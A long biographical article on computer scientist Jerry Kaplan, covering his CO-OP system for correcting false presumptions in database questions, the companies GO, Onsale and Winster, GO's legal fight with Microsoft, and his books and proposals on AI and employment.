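# Jerry Kaplan: computer scientist, entrepreneur and author on artificial intelligence

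## His doctorate and early work in artificial intelligence

Samuel Jerrold "Jerry" Kaplan (born 1952) is an American computer scientist, entrepreneur and author who began working in artificial intelligence research in the 1970s and has written about the field for general readers since 2015. He graduated from the University of Chicago in 1972 with a degree in history and philosophy of science, and earned a doctorate in computer and information science at the University of Pennsylvania in 1979. According to his biography on the course site Udemy, he was then a research associate at Stanford University until 1981, the year he co-founded the AI company Teknowledge, and later principal technologist at Lotus Development Corporation. He later started three companies: GO Corporation, which developed software for pen computers, in 1987, the auction website Onsale in 1994, and the social games site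 Winster in 2004. He is an adjunct lecturer at Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, whose profile of him lists four books, one about GO and three about AI.

### CO-OP and the loaded question

Kaplan's doctoral research concerned natural language query systems, programs that use a database to answer questions asked in ordinary English. In the 1970s most databases required a formal query language, which occasional users found tedious to learn, so several groups built programs that accepted English instead. One of them, LUNAR, answered geologists' questions about samples of moon rock. According to Paris's 1985 survey of these programs, *Towards More Graceful Interaction*, much of the early effort went into handling grammar, pronouns and spelling mistakes. Kaplan studied how a program should reply when it has parsed a question correctly but the question itself rests on a mistake.

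Kaplan called a question "loaded" if the person asking it assumes something false. His analysis in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978) starts from the convention that, in cooperative conversation, a questioner should leave the other person a choice of direct answers. There is no point in asking a question if the questioner knows that only one answer is possible.

A presupposition of a question is a proposition that every direct answer entails. If it is false, no direct answer can be correct. For example, every direct answer to "What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson?", such as Tuesday or Thursday, entails that John takes weekly piano lessons.

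Kaplan called a proposition a presumption of a question if all but one of the question's direct answers entail it. For example, every answer to "How many Bloody Marys did Bill down at the banquet?" except "zero" entails that the banquet had hard liquor. If that presumption is false, the question still has a correct direct answer, "zero", but anyone who knew that the banquet had no hard liquor could have worked it out without asking. Asking the question is therefore evidence that the questioner believes there was hard liquor at the banquet.

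More formally, let a question Q have direct answers A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ, and let P be a proposition. P is a presupposition of Q if every pair (Q, Aᵢ) entails P, and a presumption if at most one pair fails to entail it. Every presupposition is therefore also a presumption. (Linguists usually ask more of a presupposition, namely that the denial of an answer should entail it too. Kaplan set this aside as irrelevant to his purpose.)

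The looser definition suits databases because the possible answers to a request for a list nearly always include one exception, "none", which entails nothing about whether the things asked about exist. One of Kaplan's examples is "Which departments that sell knives also sell blade sharpeners?", asked of a store where no department sells knives. "None" is true, but it leaves the questioner believing that some departments sell knives, because in a cooperative conversation silence on the point counts as confirmation. The better reply is that no departments sell knives, which Kaplan called a corrective indirect response. It corrects the false presumption, and the literal answer still follows from it.

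Query systems of the time mostly answered questions literally, which Kaplan called stonewalling. He illustrated this with an invented exchange about a university course, CIS500. The user asks which students got an F in it in spring 1977, and the program returns the empty set. The user then asks whether anyone failed the course that term, and the program answers no. When the user asks how many people passed, it answers zero. These answers are correct but useless or misleading, because the university did not give CIS500 that spring. The user learns this only by asking whether the course was given.

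### How the program found the false presumption

Kaplan pointed out that the definition of a presumption describes what people do, but not how a program could compute one. The prevailing approach in AI was to give a program a large store of knowledge about the world and have it reason from that. Encoding the knowledge took a lot of work, and when the program failed it was hard to tell whether the method was wrong or the store was too small. Kaplan proposed to get as much as possible from the wording of the question instead. The sentence "John doesn't know that the Beatles broke up" implies that the Beatles did break up, and a program can treat this as a property of the verb "know" without a theory of knowledge or any facts about pop groups. He conceded that one could not reasonably call this understanding the sentence, though it "achieves the same results".

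CO-OP, the system he built on this principle, translated each question into a graph. The nodes were sets of things the user had mentioned, and the links were the relations between them. "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" became a chain of four sets: students, Fs, courses and Linguistics. The second and fourth sets had a single member each. To answer the question, the program looked for combinations of entries that satisfied all the links.

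Kaplan's central observation was that a user who asks such a question presumes that every connected part of the graph is non-empty. A chain of four has ten connected parts: four single sets, three pairs, two triples and the whole. The whole is the question itself, which leaves nine presumptions. Suppose that the database has an entry for Linguistics but no linguistics courses, and that some students have failed courses in other subjects:

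| Connected part | What the question presumes | In this database |
|---|---|---|
| students | there are students | true |
| Fs | there are grades of F | true |
| courses | there are courses | true |
| Linguistics | there is such a thing as Linguistics | true |
| students, Fs | some students got Fs | true |
| Fs, courses | there are Fs in courses | true |
| courses, Linguistics | there are linguistics courses | false |
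| students, Fs, courses | some students got Fs in courses | true |
| Fs, courses, Linguistics | there are Fs in linguistics courses | false |

CO-OP first ran the full query and, if that returned anything, gave the answer. Otherwise, it ran each connected part as a separate query and looked for the smallest that returned nothing. Here a pair and a triple both came back empty, and the triple contained the pair, so CO-OP used the pair and replied that it did not know of any linguistics courses. A reply that there were no Fs in linguistics courses would also have been true, but it would not have corrected the mistaken assumption that there were such courses.

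The method is economical because each part of the graph is already a well-formed query. Checking therefore requires only a small additional control program, and a successful question takes no extra time. The procedure that generates the presumptions also requires no knowledge of students or courses. A differently worded question would produce different presumptions, which Kaplan counted as an advantage because the correction then comes in the user's own terms.

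### The trial and its limits

Kaplan demonstrated CO-OP on a live database from the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Boulder, Colorado, that tracked the center's computer users, projects and research sponsors. The session follows an imaginary head of a computer science department looking for research money. When asked who sponsors active projects in mass storage, the program replies that it knows of no projects in mass storage. When asked who sponsors research in computer science, it replies that it knows of no one who does. The department head then requests a list of research areas, narrows the search, and asks what NASA Headquarters sponsors in numerical methods. The answer is nothing, but this time the program finds no false presumption to correct, so it gives that answer and offers a list of what NASA Headquarters sponsors in any area.

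The last question of the session is "Who is the contact at Nasa Headquarters?" The user wrongly assumed that there was only one contact, when there was one for each project. CO-OP listed them all without correcting the assumption. Kaplan reasonably presented this as tolerance of loose wording, but it also shows a limit of the method, because a test for empty sets cannot detect a mistake about number.

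The session is weak evidence. It shows that the program ran on a database that an outside organization had built for its own purposes, which many prototypes could not do. But the user was hypothetical, and Kaplan chose the questions. He gave no figures on how many questions from real users CO-OP could parse, how often those questions contained false presumptions, or whether people found the corrections helpful. This was normal at the time. Of 42 papers on natural language at the main international AI conference of 1977, only four described any serious attempt at evaluation.

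Paris credits Kaplan as the first researcher to work on correcting users' misconceptions, and identifies a gap in CO-OP that other researchers then tried to fill. The program checked what the database contained but not what its rules allowed. If someone asks which undergraduates teach courses, CO-OP can reply that it found none. If the university forbids undergraduates to teach, that reply wrongly suggests that some might teach next term. Eric Mays designed a model of permissible relations to catch misconceptions about what the rules allowed, and Kathleen McCoy worked on what a good correction should include beyond the denial.

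Kaplan returned to the system in a journal article, *Cooperative Responses from a Portable Natural Language Query System* (1982). The system was "portable" in that moving it to a new database required no change to the code that computed presumptions, but someone still had to supply a vocabulary linking English words to the new database's contents. In *Designing a Portable Natural Language Database Query System* (1984), Kaplan described the effort of installing such systems for each new database as a barrier to their acceptance.

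### The idea in a later benchmark

Researchers working on neural language models returned to the corrective response more than forty years later. For *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) collected about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Annotators read each question alongside the reply other users had voted best, and judged whether that reply exposed a false presupposition. If it did, they wrote down the presupposition and a correction. About a quarter of the questions contained a false presupposition. The team took the form of the correction from Kaplan's 1978 paper, in which the proper response to such a question is to negate what it falsely assumes.

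The benchmark has two tasks, detecting a false presupposition and writing the correction. Yu and colleagues scored models' detection out of 100, giving equal weight to questions with and without a false presupposition. Random guessing scored 47.8.

| What the model or person had to go on | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the top-voted comment | 75.6 | 85.1 |
| The question and a search for evidence | 67.1 | 70.9 |
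| The question alone | 66.9 | not measured |

The people searched the web, while the models searched Wikipedia, which barely helped them. When the team examined the false presuppositions that one model had missed, it traced 86% of the misses to a failure to retrieve the right evidence. GPT-3, then a leading language model, also did poorly in a small trial. Most of its answers contained factual errors, and they did not explicitly identify the false assumption. These results describe the models of 2022 and are now mainly of historical interest.

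They do help to explain why CO-OP could work with so little. In a database query, the contents of the database count as the truth, so an empty result is all the evidence the program needs. Questions about the world at large have no such single authority. In *CREPE*, people without the top-voted comment often disagreed with the official label because the question was ambiguous or web sources conflicted, which suggests how much this matters. These questions also contain a wider range of mistakes. In a sample of 50 with false presuppositions, only 6% wrongly assumed that something existed, the type of error CO-OP could catch. Far more misdescribed how a thing behaves or what causes it. The sample is small and comes from forum users rather than database users, but it seems safe to say that Kaplan solved a tractable part of the problem and that the rest needed different tools.

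### From the laboratory to commercial software

While still at Pennsylvania, Kaplan wrote software for the Synergy, a digital keyboard synthesizer made by Digital Keyboards. It had 32 digital oscillators and 24 built-in voices, and the composer Wendy Carlos used it on her album *Digital Moonscapes*. The manual for Synergize, a present-day program that edits the instrument's sounds, gives the Synergy's release date as 1981, while MusicRadar's *Blast from the past* gives 1982. The underlying technology came from Hal Alles, a researcher at Bell Laboratories, and had already appeared in a $27,000 development machine in 1979. Analog synthesizers with keyboards had been on sale for about a decade, and Kaplan's contribution was the software for one digital model, so the Freeman Spogli Institute profile is much too broad in listing "electronic keyboard musical instruments" among his inventions.

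At Stanford from 1979 he continued to work on query systems, and he represented the university on a panel about natural-language interfaces chaired by Gary Hendrix of the research institute SRI International. Commercial interest in AI, however, was by then gathering around expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists to a narrow problem. A rule might state that a machine with one component also needs another, and the program reaches a conclusion by chaining many such rules together. The best-known commercial example was XCon, which chose the parts for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers from tens of thousands of alternatives. According to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, it saved the company $25 million a year.

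Kaplan and some twenty other computer scientists founded Teknowledge in July 1981. Its leaflet *Knowledge Engineering Services*, from that August, offers clients training and software tools for building expert systems. The company's most prominent figure was Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor and a founder of the field. Teknowledge went public in 1986. In *AI memories*, published on Software Memories, an analyst who helped the company raise money calls it the most hyped of the expert system firms and thinks it did little about the technology's underlying difficulties. Kaplan's duties there are harder to establish than his status as a co-founder. In *The Industrialization of Artificial Intelligence* (1984), he described how the press, financiers and entrepreneurs had crowded into a once quiet academic community, and proposed to begin with the reasons for their interest.

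Kaplan put his work on databases to commercial use through Hendrix, who wanted to let people query small computers in English. Hendrix said at the Computer History Museum's *PC Software Workshop* (2004) that the project began with a $25,000 grant from the US National Science Foundation, with $250,000 to follow. The first prototype, on an Apple II, could parse sentences but had no database to query. Kaplan later built the database part as a consultant, according to Computer Chronicles Revisited, a blog about a 1980s television series on computing.

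The project became Q&A, which the software company Symantec launched in September 1985 for $299. Q&A combined a filing program and a word processor with an "intelligent assistant" that took commands in English. When a user asked it to find the salespeople who earned more than $15,000, it displayed its interpretation of the request and asked whether to go ahead. In *Bringing Natural Language Processing to the Microcomputer Market*, Hendrix credits three colleagues, Dan Gordon, Brett Walter and Denis Coleman, with the major contributions to the assistant. Kaplan is not among them, so Q&A cannot be treated as a commercial version of CO-OP. It is unclear how much of his database code remained in the finished product.

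By the time Q&A appeared, Kaplan was at Lotus. Computer Chronicles Revisited summarizes an early 1986 episode of the same television series in which the hosts asked him whether a rival's menu-driven query program was really artificial intelligence. He did not think the label suited any product. He described AI as an approach to programming that mainly interested developers, and he expected it to help ordinary software interpret what users intended instead of merely executing their commands.

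Kaplan developed Lotus Agenda with Mitchell Kapor, the founder of Lotus, and Edward Belove. Users typed notes and tasks as short free text, and the program filed them under categories such as people, projects and dates, partly by matching words in the text. According to Kaplan's Udemy biography, it was the first personal information management software.

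## The companies he founded, from pen computers to online auctions

Kaplan and Kapor came up with the idea for GO Corporation in 1987, on a flight from Boston to San Francisco in Kapor's private jet. They imagined a portable, pen-operated computer that would help a busy person stay organized. *Startup* (1995), in the trade journal Pen-Based Computing, summarizes this story from Kaplan's memoir of the company. Kapor wanted to start the project himself, but the people involved could not agree on what the machine should be, and he suggested that Kaplan pursue it.

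Kaplan pitched the idea to the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins Caufield & Byers without slides, a prototype or a business plan. He threw his leather portfolio onto the table and told the partners that it was a model of the next step in the computer revolution. The firm committed $1.5 million. Kaplan recruited two co-founders, Kevin Doren and Robert Carr, who was then at the software company Ashton-Tate. They incorporated GO on August 14, 1987.

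### How PenPoint worked

GO's main product was PenPoint, an operating system for pen computers. The company explained the system's design in *The PenPoint Technical Papers* (1992), a promotional document with an introduction by Kaplan. GO decided to write a new system rather than take the obvious shortcut of adding a layer of pen software to an existing desktop system. Such a layer translates pen strokes into mouse movements and key presses, so the user has to press a button to show whether a stroke is writing or a command, and tap on a picture of a keyboard to enter control characters. The user also still has to start programs, open and save files, and navigate directories.

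PenPoint presented everything on the computer as a notebook. The first page was a table of contents, and touching a page number opened the document on that page. When the user turned to a page, the system started the right program and loaded the data, then filed the previous document and closed its program. Users therefore seldom had to think about programs or files.

Users gave PenPoint commands through 11 basic pen gestures, such as an X to delete something or a flick to turn the page. A circle might be the letter O, an instruction to correct a word, a shape in a drawing or part of a signature. Each program specified the kind of input required at that point, and PenPoint used this to interpret the mark, so users did not have to select a mode.

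Users wrote on a pad on the screen, and PenPoint converted their handwriting to text and let them correct mistakes before inserting it. The system could learn an individual's writing and could also store notes as ink without converting them. GO emphasized the share of whole words read correctly, since that determines how many corrections a user has to make. This standard is much harder to meet than accuracy on single letters. If a program reads 95% of letters correctly and its errors are independent, it gets only about 77% of five-letter words right.

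The system was also designed for people on the move. When users turned the computer back on, it opened to the page they had left, and it kept documents to be printed or faxed in an "out box" until they plugged in a cable.

Independent developers admired much of this. Valdes, a programmer who had written PenPoint applications, praised the system's "innovative design and elegant architecture" in *Book Review*, his review of Kaplan's memoir. He singled out its ability to place one document inside another while keeping both editable, a feature mainstream systems were only then beginning to copy.

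The Freeman Spogli Institute profile credits Kaplan with inventing handheld tablet computers. That is wrong if it means he invented the first one. In 1989, GRiD Systems introduced the GRiDPad, a pen-operated computer light enough to hold in one hand, according to Pen-Based Computing's timeline of the industry. GRiD was still the only company shipping a pen computer in North America when other firms began announcing software for PenPoint. In 1992, GO made the narrower and more plausible claim that PenPoint was the only general-purpose operating system designed for mobile pen computers.

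### GO's partners and its end

GO needed other companies to write programs for PenPoint and to build computers that ran it. Microsoft was among the first it approached. Bill Gates, Microsoft's chief executive, visited in July 1988, and in February 1989 Microsoft signed an agreement to work with GO on applications. Under the agreement, Microsoft engineer Lloyd Frink saw confidential material. Microsoft later developed a rival, Windows for Pen Computing (also called PenWindows), which added pen features to Windows.

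Kaplan also visited Apple in 1988, but Apple developed its own pen device, the Newton. IBM licensed GO's software and used PenPoint in a tablet that was the first product to carry the ThinkPad name. According to the Publishers Weekly review of Kaplan's memoir, *Startup*, he persuaded IBM to invest tens of millions of dollars. But he complained in the memoir that IBM's constant requests and renegotiations delayed the product even though the insurer State Farm was ready to buy. IBM also nearly made a deal with Apple to market the Newton.

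GO announced PenPoint in January 1991 and released it to customers in April 1992. In 1991 it also spun off its hardware unit as EO. The new company made the EO Personal Communicator, a pen computer that could also work as a cellular phone and used AT&T's low-power Hobbit processor. AT&T bought EO in 1993.

By then GO was running out of money. It had spent about $75 million, as much as $2 million a month, and by Kaplan's account never had meaningful sales. It merged into EO in January 1994, under AT&T's ownership, and within weeks AT&T canceled the Hobbit. EO shut down that July. Most GO employees got little for their work, though some who had moved to EO cashed in their shares when AT&T bought it.

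### Why GO failed

When the memoir came out, Kaplan mainly blamed timing. "We were quite a bit earlier than we ought to have been," he told the Los Angeles Times (1995). Kirkus Reviews (1995) concluded more bluntly that nobody really wanted a portable computer driven by handwriting. Pen-Based Computing's reviewer could not recall seeing even Kaplan with a pen computer at public events, where he carried a leather portfolio instead.

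Valdes thought that the memoir played down the product's faults. He said the machines were too heavy and expensive, the software had bugs and took four minutes to boot, and the handwriting recognition, like everyone else's, was not good enough for its market. His main criticism was that PenPoint was hard to program. Four skilled engineers had spent four months on a prototype application for it, and he reproduced the application for PenWindows in three weeks of part-time work. His task was somewhat easier because the first version had settled the design, but that is unlikely to account for the difference between roughly 16 months of labor and less than one. Valdes considered PenWindows badly designed, but its developers could use familiar Windows tools.

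Hardware changes made things worse for companies writing PenPoint software. Dan Bricklin, co-creator of the first electronic spreadsheet, recalls on DigiBarn that GO moved from Intel's 80286 processor to the 80386 and then to the Hobbit, and that developers had to update their programs each time.

Evidence about Microsoft's conduct emerged ten years later, in a Minnesota class action that accused the company of overcharging for its software. *Jury Sees Gates Letter to Intel Chief* (Freed, 2004) reported that lawyers showed the jury a letter Gates had sent to Andy Grove, the head of Intel, in June 1990. Gates wrote that he viewed an Intel investment in GO as "an anti-Microsoft move" and asked Grove not to make one. *New eMail Tales in Microsoft’s Minn. Case* quotes an internal email from the same month, which shows that Microsoft employees had already tried and failed to talk Intel's staff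 out of investing.

Kaplan testified that Intel had indicated it would invest about $10 million, but Microsoft's lawyers pointed out that his memoir gave the figure as $5 million. Intel eventually invested $3 million on condition that GO keep it secret. Kaplan said a public endorsement from Intel would have attracted every other investor, and he called its loss devastating. Microsoft's lawyer replied that "the reason his company failed is because his company failed," and that Gates had failed to stop Intel's investment.

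The letter proves that Microsoft tried to block the deal. Kaplan infers that the letter led Intel to demand secrecy and that an endorsement would have saved GO.

There is better evidence that GO lost a customer because the customer feared Microsoft. In 1993 the computer maker Compaq compared the two systems for a planned handheld device. Its staff concluded that GO's better met users' needs, but expected Microsoft to try to sabotage the connection between the device and desktop computers. GO Computer's *Complaint for Violations of the Cartwright Act* (2005), which Kaplan's lawyers filed in the later suit described below, quotes further Compaq documents from the Minnesota trial. In one of them, an executive warned that a deal with GO might stress relations with Microsoft "to the breaking point". Compaq chose Microsoft. Kaplan's lawyers selected these passages, and Microsoft objected that documents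 of this kind were old and out of context, but the words are Compaq's own and do not depend on Kaplan's memory.

The complaint also quotes internal Microsoft messages. In one, an employee told Gates that "our primary mission right now is to stop GO". Frink, the engineer who had visited GO, sent executives a packet of GO's preliminary specifications and suggested using some of its ideas in something Microsoft could build within a year. This supports part of Kaplan's charge that Microsoft misused confidential information, but it does not show how much of PenWindows came from GO. Frink also reported that GO had kept him well away from its handwriting recognition software.

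Marlin Eller, a former Microsoft developer who worked on PenWindows, later boasted in a book that the purpose of PenWindows was to prevent GO from selling software, and that "we shut down GO". Microsoft withdrew PenWindows a few months after EO closed, which Kaplan presented as further proof. The withdrawal also fits a simpler explanation, that there was hardly any market for pen software. Apple's Newton, which did not depend on Microsoft or on computer makers that feared Microsoft, also sold poorly until Apple dropped it in 1998.

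Microsoft clearly set out to stop GO and probably cost it business. But GO probably would not have survived anyway, at least in the form Kaplan planned, because it was spending up to $2 million a month on a product that was hard to program for and that few people wanted to buy.

### "Startup" as a source

*Startup: A Silicon Valley Adventure* is sometimes dated 1994 and sometimes 1995. Kaplan wrote it in 1994, and Houghton Mifflin published it on May 3, 1995.

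The book is better documented than most business memoirs. According to Valdes, Kaplan dictated a diary onto tape three times a week for seven years, producing a thousand pages of notes, and also had company documents and 50 megabytes of archived email. But Valdes found the characters almost like those of a comic book, and thought the scenes, with their long stretches of dialogue, were "true in essence" though perhaps not word for word.

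Kaplan presents GO's story as a warning about a young company with bad timing, overly speculative technology and a market that is not ready. He accepts some of the blame but assigns much of it to Microsoft, IBM and AT&T. Valdes noted that Kaplan never states outright that Microsoft stole GO's ideas, and leaves this to other people in the book. In one scene, Gates telephones shortly after Kaplan has met federal antitrust investigators. Gates mentions that he has already spent more than $4 million on a single lawsuit, Microsoft's dispute with Apple over the look and feel of its software. Kaplan, who gives the only account of the call, took this as a threat.

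Reviewers liked the book, and *Business Week* named it one of the ten best business books of 1995. Salon (1998) remarked that it had outlasted the pen-computing boom it described. The book is a good source for what Kaplan saw and thought at the time, and for dates and deals he could check against his files. It is weaker on the product itself, which Valdes attributed partly to the book's intended readers and partly to Kaplan giving up hands-on development early to raise money and make deals.

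### The suit against Microsoft

Kaplan's public position hardened in 2005. By then, GO's legal claims belonged to Lucent, which AT&T had spun off. Kaplan formed a new company, GO Computer, and in April Lucent transferred the claims to him and the company in return for 30% of anything they won. On June 29 they sued Microsoft in federal court and in a California state court, alleging that Microsoft had stolen GO's trade secrets and pressured Intel, computer makers and software developers to abandon GO. According to the California complaint, GO would otherwise have been worth more than $200 million when it shut down.

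This is hard to reconcile with the memoir's account of a company ahead of its market. The Minnesota documents had since given Kaplan new evidence, but he also now stood to profit from blaming Microsoft.

The federal courts never considered whether the accusations were true. Federal law gives an antitrust plaintiff four years from the injury to sue. GO had closed in January 1994, so its deadline passed in January 1998. A government antitrust case against the same defendant can suspend the deadline for private plaintiffs, but the Justice Department did not file its case until May 1998, four months too late. Kaplan's lawyers therefore argued that Microsoft had concealed its wrongdoing, in which case the four years would start only when he should have discovered it.

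Judge Motz (2006), in *GO Computer, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp*, rejected this, and a federal appeals court upheld his decision on November 19, 2007. Judge Wilkinson (2007), in *GO Computer, Incorporated v. Microsoft Corporation*, listed what Kaplan already knew by 1992. He had met the Federal Trade Commission twice, and in 1991 one of its investigators had told him the matter looked like a "textbook case of abuse of monopoly power". He had also reported what manufacturers told him about Microsoft's restrictive licenses and consulted a law firm about suing over intellectual property. The firm thought that case was strong, but Kaplan decided not to sue, partly because of the cost. He testified that as of 1991 he regarded Microsoft as a "bunch of thieves". The memoir also counted against him because it described him hearing about the licenses before he met the commission.

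Microsoft settled the California suit before trial, according to Law360's *Microsoft Settles Go Computer's Antitrust Case Before Trial*, so no court ruled on Kaplan's account of why GO failed. In a separate case in 2008, a jury found that Microsoft's tablet software infringed a GO patent on pen interfaces. The verdict is some evidence that GO's work was original, but it doesn't prove that Microsoft copied it, since a company can infringe a patent without copying.

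### Onsale

Kaplan co-founded Onsale in 1994, the year GO collapsed, and the site opened in 1995. It auctioned mainly computers and electronics from manufacturers such as Apple, Compaq and Sony, and later added sporting goods, jewelry and food. Unlike eBay, where members of the public sold to one another, Onsale was a business selling to consumers.

Onsale often had many units of the same item, so it used a format called the Yankee auction. If it offered ten identical printers, the ten highest bidders each got one and paid what they had bid, so one person might pay $180 and another $140 for the same model. When bids tied, priority went to the bidder who wanted more units, then to the one who had bid earlier. Software replaced the auctioneer, recording the bids, displaying the current winners and closing the auction. Kaplan and his co-founder Alan Fisher patented the system, and the patents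 reportedly passed later to eBay and Amazon.

At its height in the mid-1990s, the site received about two million hits a day. The number of visitors was far lower, because each file requested counts as a hit and one page can contain several files. Onsale went public in 1997. In 1999 it merged with Egghead, a software retailer that had closed its stores to sell online, in a deal worth about $400 million. The merged company took the Egghead name and filed for bankruptcy in August 2001. Amazon bought the name and some other assets for a small fraction of the merger's value.

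Kaplan's Onsale opened about five months before eBay and was certainly among the earliest auction sites on the web. The Freeman Spogli Institute profile describes it as the world's first internet auction website, though a smaller, now forgotten site could have come first. That claim is more defensible than the profile's description of Kaplan as the inventor of online auctions, which is false as it stands because people were already auctioning goods through internet newsgroup posts and email before Onsale existed. The safest description is that Onsale was the first to turn web auctions into a large retail business.

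### Winster

Kaplan started the games site Winster in 2004 and was its chief executive for eight years. Its simple multiplayer games rewarded players more for helping one another than for competing, and the site encouraged them to make friends. Winster received its first venture funding in 2007, from U.S. Venture Partners, and had raised $5 million by 2011, far less than the $75 million GO had spent.

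## His Stanford teaching and his three books on AI

By 2015 Kaplan was back at Stanford as a fellow of CodeX, the law school's Center for Legal Informatics, and was teaching in the computer science department. CodeX specializes in computational law, which aims to automate legal reasoning. Its researchers try to write legal rules in a form that computers can apply, so that a program could determine, for example, whether a claim meets the terms of an insurance policy. CodeX also develops tools for lawyers and courts, and uses data to model how legal systems behave.

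Sources disagree on how long the fellowship lasted, and some call it brief. Reviewers and interviewers described him as a fellow from August 2015 to November 2016, so it lasted at least 15 months. He was still a fellow when the Freeman Spogli Institute's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law announced his appointment as an adjunct professor, in an undated notice that mentions his 2016 book. He was to work with the political scientists Francis Fukuyama and Larry Diamond on the internet, social media and democracy. An undated biography adds the title of strategic director. The Freeman Spogli Institute now lists him as an adjunct lecturer in both computer science and its master's program in international policy, and no longer mentions CodeX.

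Kaplan has taught at least two courses on AI and society. Béchard (2019) reports in *Time Out for Ethics* that Kaplan told students in CS122, a course on the philosophy, ethics and impact of AI, that the field had been a free-for-all and now needed professional standards. He was teaching the other course, CS22A, by May 2017, when Omohundro gave a guest lecture, according to Omohundro's *Stanford CS22a Social and Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

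CS22A is a one-unit lecture course that requires no programming, and law and business students can take it for credit. Stanford Law School's *The Social & Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* describes the course for the winters from 2023–24 to 2025–26. Kaplan explains how generative AI works and where it fails, then turns to its effects on jobs, medicine, education, the courts, warfare and politics. He also discusses whether superintelligence would doom humanity and whether investors have created an AI bubble.

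### "Humans Need Not Apply"

Kaplan's first book on AI, *Humans Need Not Apply* (2015), grew out of lectures at Stanford's AI laboratory. He treats AI as the latest stage in the history of automation. In a 2016 Carnegie Council interview about the book, also titled *Humans Need Not Apply*, he pointed out that "calculator" was once the title of a well-paid job that required training and close attention. When machines of the 1940s did the same sums faster and more accurately, people thought the machines were intelligent, though hardly anyone now thinks that of a pocket calculator. Kaplan expected opinion about machines that drive or translate to shift in the same way. A translation program of the time found correlations in millions of paired texts without, in his view, understanding them.

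The example shows that a machine can perform a task without the abilities a person would use for it. But Kaplan also assumed that machines were not generalizing from one task to others. That was a fair description of the programs of 2016, but it is much harder to maintain now that a single model can translate, write software and answer legal questions, so the comparison with a calculator has become weaker.

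Kaplan named two kinds of automation. "Synthetic intellects" are programs that learn from large amounts of data and do mental work, such as diagnosing a disease. "Forged laborers" combine sensors with moving parts and do physical work, such as gardening or digging ditches. Together they affect both office and manual jobs, so workers cannot count on avoiding automation by moving from one kind of job to the other.

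Kaplan worried most about how quickly AI would change work. Porchlight Books' review *Humans Need Not Apply* (2015), which quotes the book at length, describes his comparison with global warming, where the danger is that the change happens too fast for living things to adapt. Farming employed about 80% of American workers in the early 1800s and employs about 1.5% today. That change took two centuries. Kaplan asked readers to imagine it happening in two decades, and thought AI would bring a shift on that scale.

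Kaplan argued that retraining would lag because the institutions that pay for it are set up for people who learn one skill when young and use it until they retire. Students can borrow to study almost any subject, whether or not employers want it, while mid-career workers have no good way to pay for retraining. The result would be structural unemployment, in which jobs exist but job seekers lack the skills for them.

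Kaplan expected the gains to go to owners of capital because they can afford the machines. When steam-powered mills put weavers out of work, the mill owners got rich. He thought Karl Marx was right that workers lose the struggle with capital, but that Marx had defined workers too narrowly. Kaplan counted managers and doctors as workers too, and thought the wealthy may eventually need "few, if any, people to work for them at all".

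This is hard to reconcile with his optimism about jobs. At the Carnegie Council he said there would "almost certainly be jobs", because a richer society would pay for new kinds of work, such as competitive gaming and growing prize orchids. An audience member replied that one cannot always extrapolate from the past. The two positions are consistent if mass displacement is a temporary stage before new occupations emerge. But if the wealthy need hardly anyone, that stage does not end, and retraining will not help much.

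Gilbey (2015), reviewing the book for Times Higher Education in *Humans Need Not Apply*, liked it but found it thin in places. It covered so much, with such brief examples, that he went to the references for clarification. The Economist's reviewer, reprinted in the Star Tribune's *Business bookshelf* (2015), was more enthusiastic, noting that others had raised the same problems but considering Kaplan unique in devising solutions.

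### The job mortgage

Kaplan's remedy for outdated skills is the job mortgage, a loan for vocational training. He traced the underlying idea, that lenders should treat training as an investment, to the economist Milton Friedman and others. It works as follows:

1. An employer agrees to hire a person who acquires a particular skill, and receives a tax break in return.
2. A private lender pays for the training.
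3. The borrower repays the loan out of later wages, up to a fixed proportion of income.
4. If the wages never come, the lender bears the loss. The borrower's future labor is the only security, much as a house is the only security for some home mortgages.

Suppose that a nursing course costs $20,000, and that the borrower agrees to repay $24,000 at no more than 10% of wages for up to ten years. (These figures are illustrative, and the time limit is an added assumption.)

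| After the course | Job mortgage | Ordinary loan of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Earns $50,000 a year | Pays $5,000 a year and clears the debt in under five years | Owes $24,000 |
| Earns $20,000 a year | Pays $2,000 a year, or $20,000 in all | Owes $24,000 |
| Finds no work | Pays nothing | Owes $24,000 |

If every graduate either gets the $50,000 job or finds nothing, the lender breaks even when five in six get the job. It would therefore refuse to finance a course that placed only 70% of its students. Kaplan wanted this effect. He thought lenders would pay to train nurses, who were in demand, but not more lawyers, and that schools would change what they taught.

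Income-share agreements, in which students pay for a course with a share of their later earnings, are a partial test. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, brought a case against Sollers, a school that encouraged some students to sign agreements that generally took 10–20% of their income for two years. The agency alleged that many of the employers Sollers advertised as partners had no partnership with it. Time reported on a student who finished a sales course at Flockjay and waited weeks for the introductions to employers it had promised. She then found a job on her own, but a collection company still pursued her for the tuition.

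Unlike these schemes, Kaplan's plan has the employer make its commitment before the student borrows. That safeguard only helps if someone verifies the commitment and it still holds when the course ends. As with the Flockjay agreement, if repayment depends on income alone, a borrower can end up paying for training that had nothing to do with getting the job.

If skills become outdated as fast as Kaplan expected, lenders cannot count on any skill to earn ten years of wages, and they will charge more for a job mortgage or refuse to offer one. Older workers, who are the most likely to need a second occupation, would find it hardest to borrow because they have fewer working years to pledge. The job mortgage looks more useful for moving people into occupations with stable demand than for helping them through the rapid change Kaplan predicted.

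### The public benefit index

Kaplan's remedy for inequality is the public benefit index, a government-certified measure of how widely people own a company's shares. A company with a high score would pay corporate tax at a lower rate, which would give companies a reason to spread their shares. If the rate were 20% for a widely owned company and 30% for a closely held one, the widely owned company would keep $50 million more of a $500 million profit.

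Many people have no savings to buy shares with, so Kaplan also proposed that the government let people choose companies in which to invest some of their Social Security money, the funds behind the national pension. As AI companies made large profits with few employees, the public would receive more of the gains through ownership, even if it received less through wages.

He meant the plan to distribute future growth without confiscating existing wealth. At the Carnegie Council he said that the US economy doubles about every 40 years (roughly 1.75% growth a year), and that the question was who would get the second half. He also supported a guaranteed basic income or a negative income tax, which pays people whose earnings fall below a set level. He compared this with the Homestead Acts, under which the government gave land, then the country's main form of wealth, to people willing to work it.

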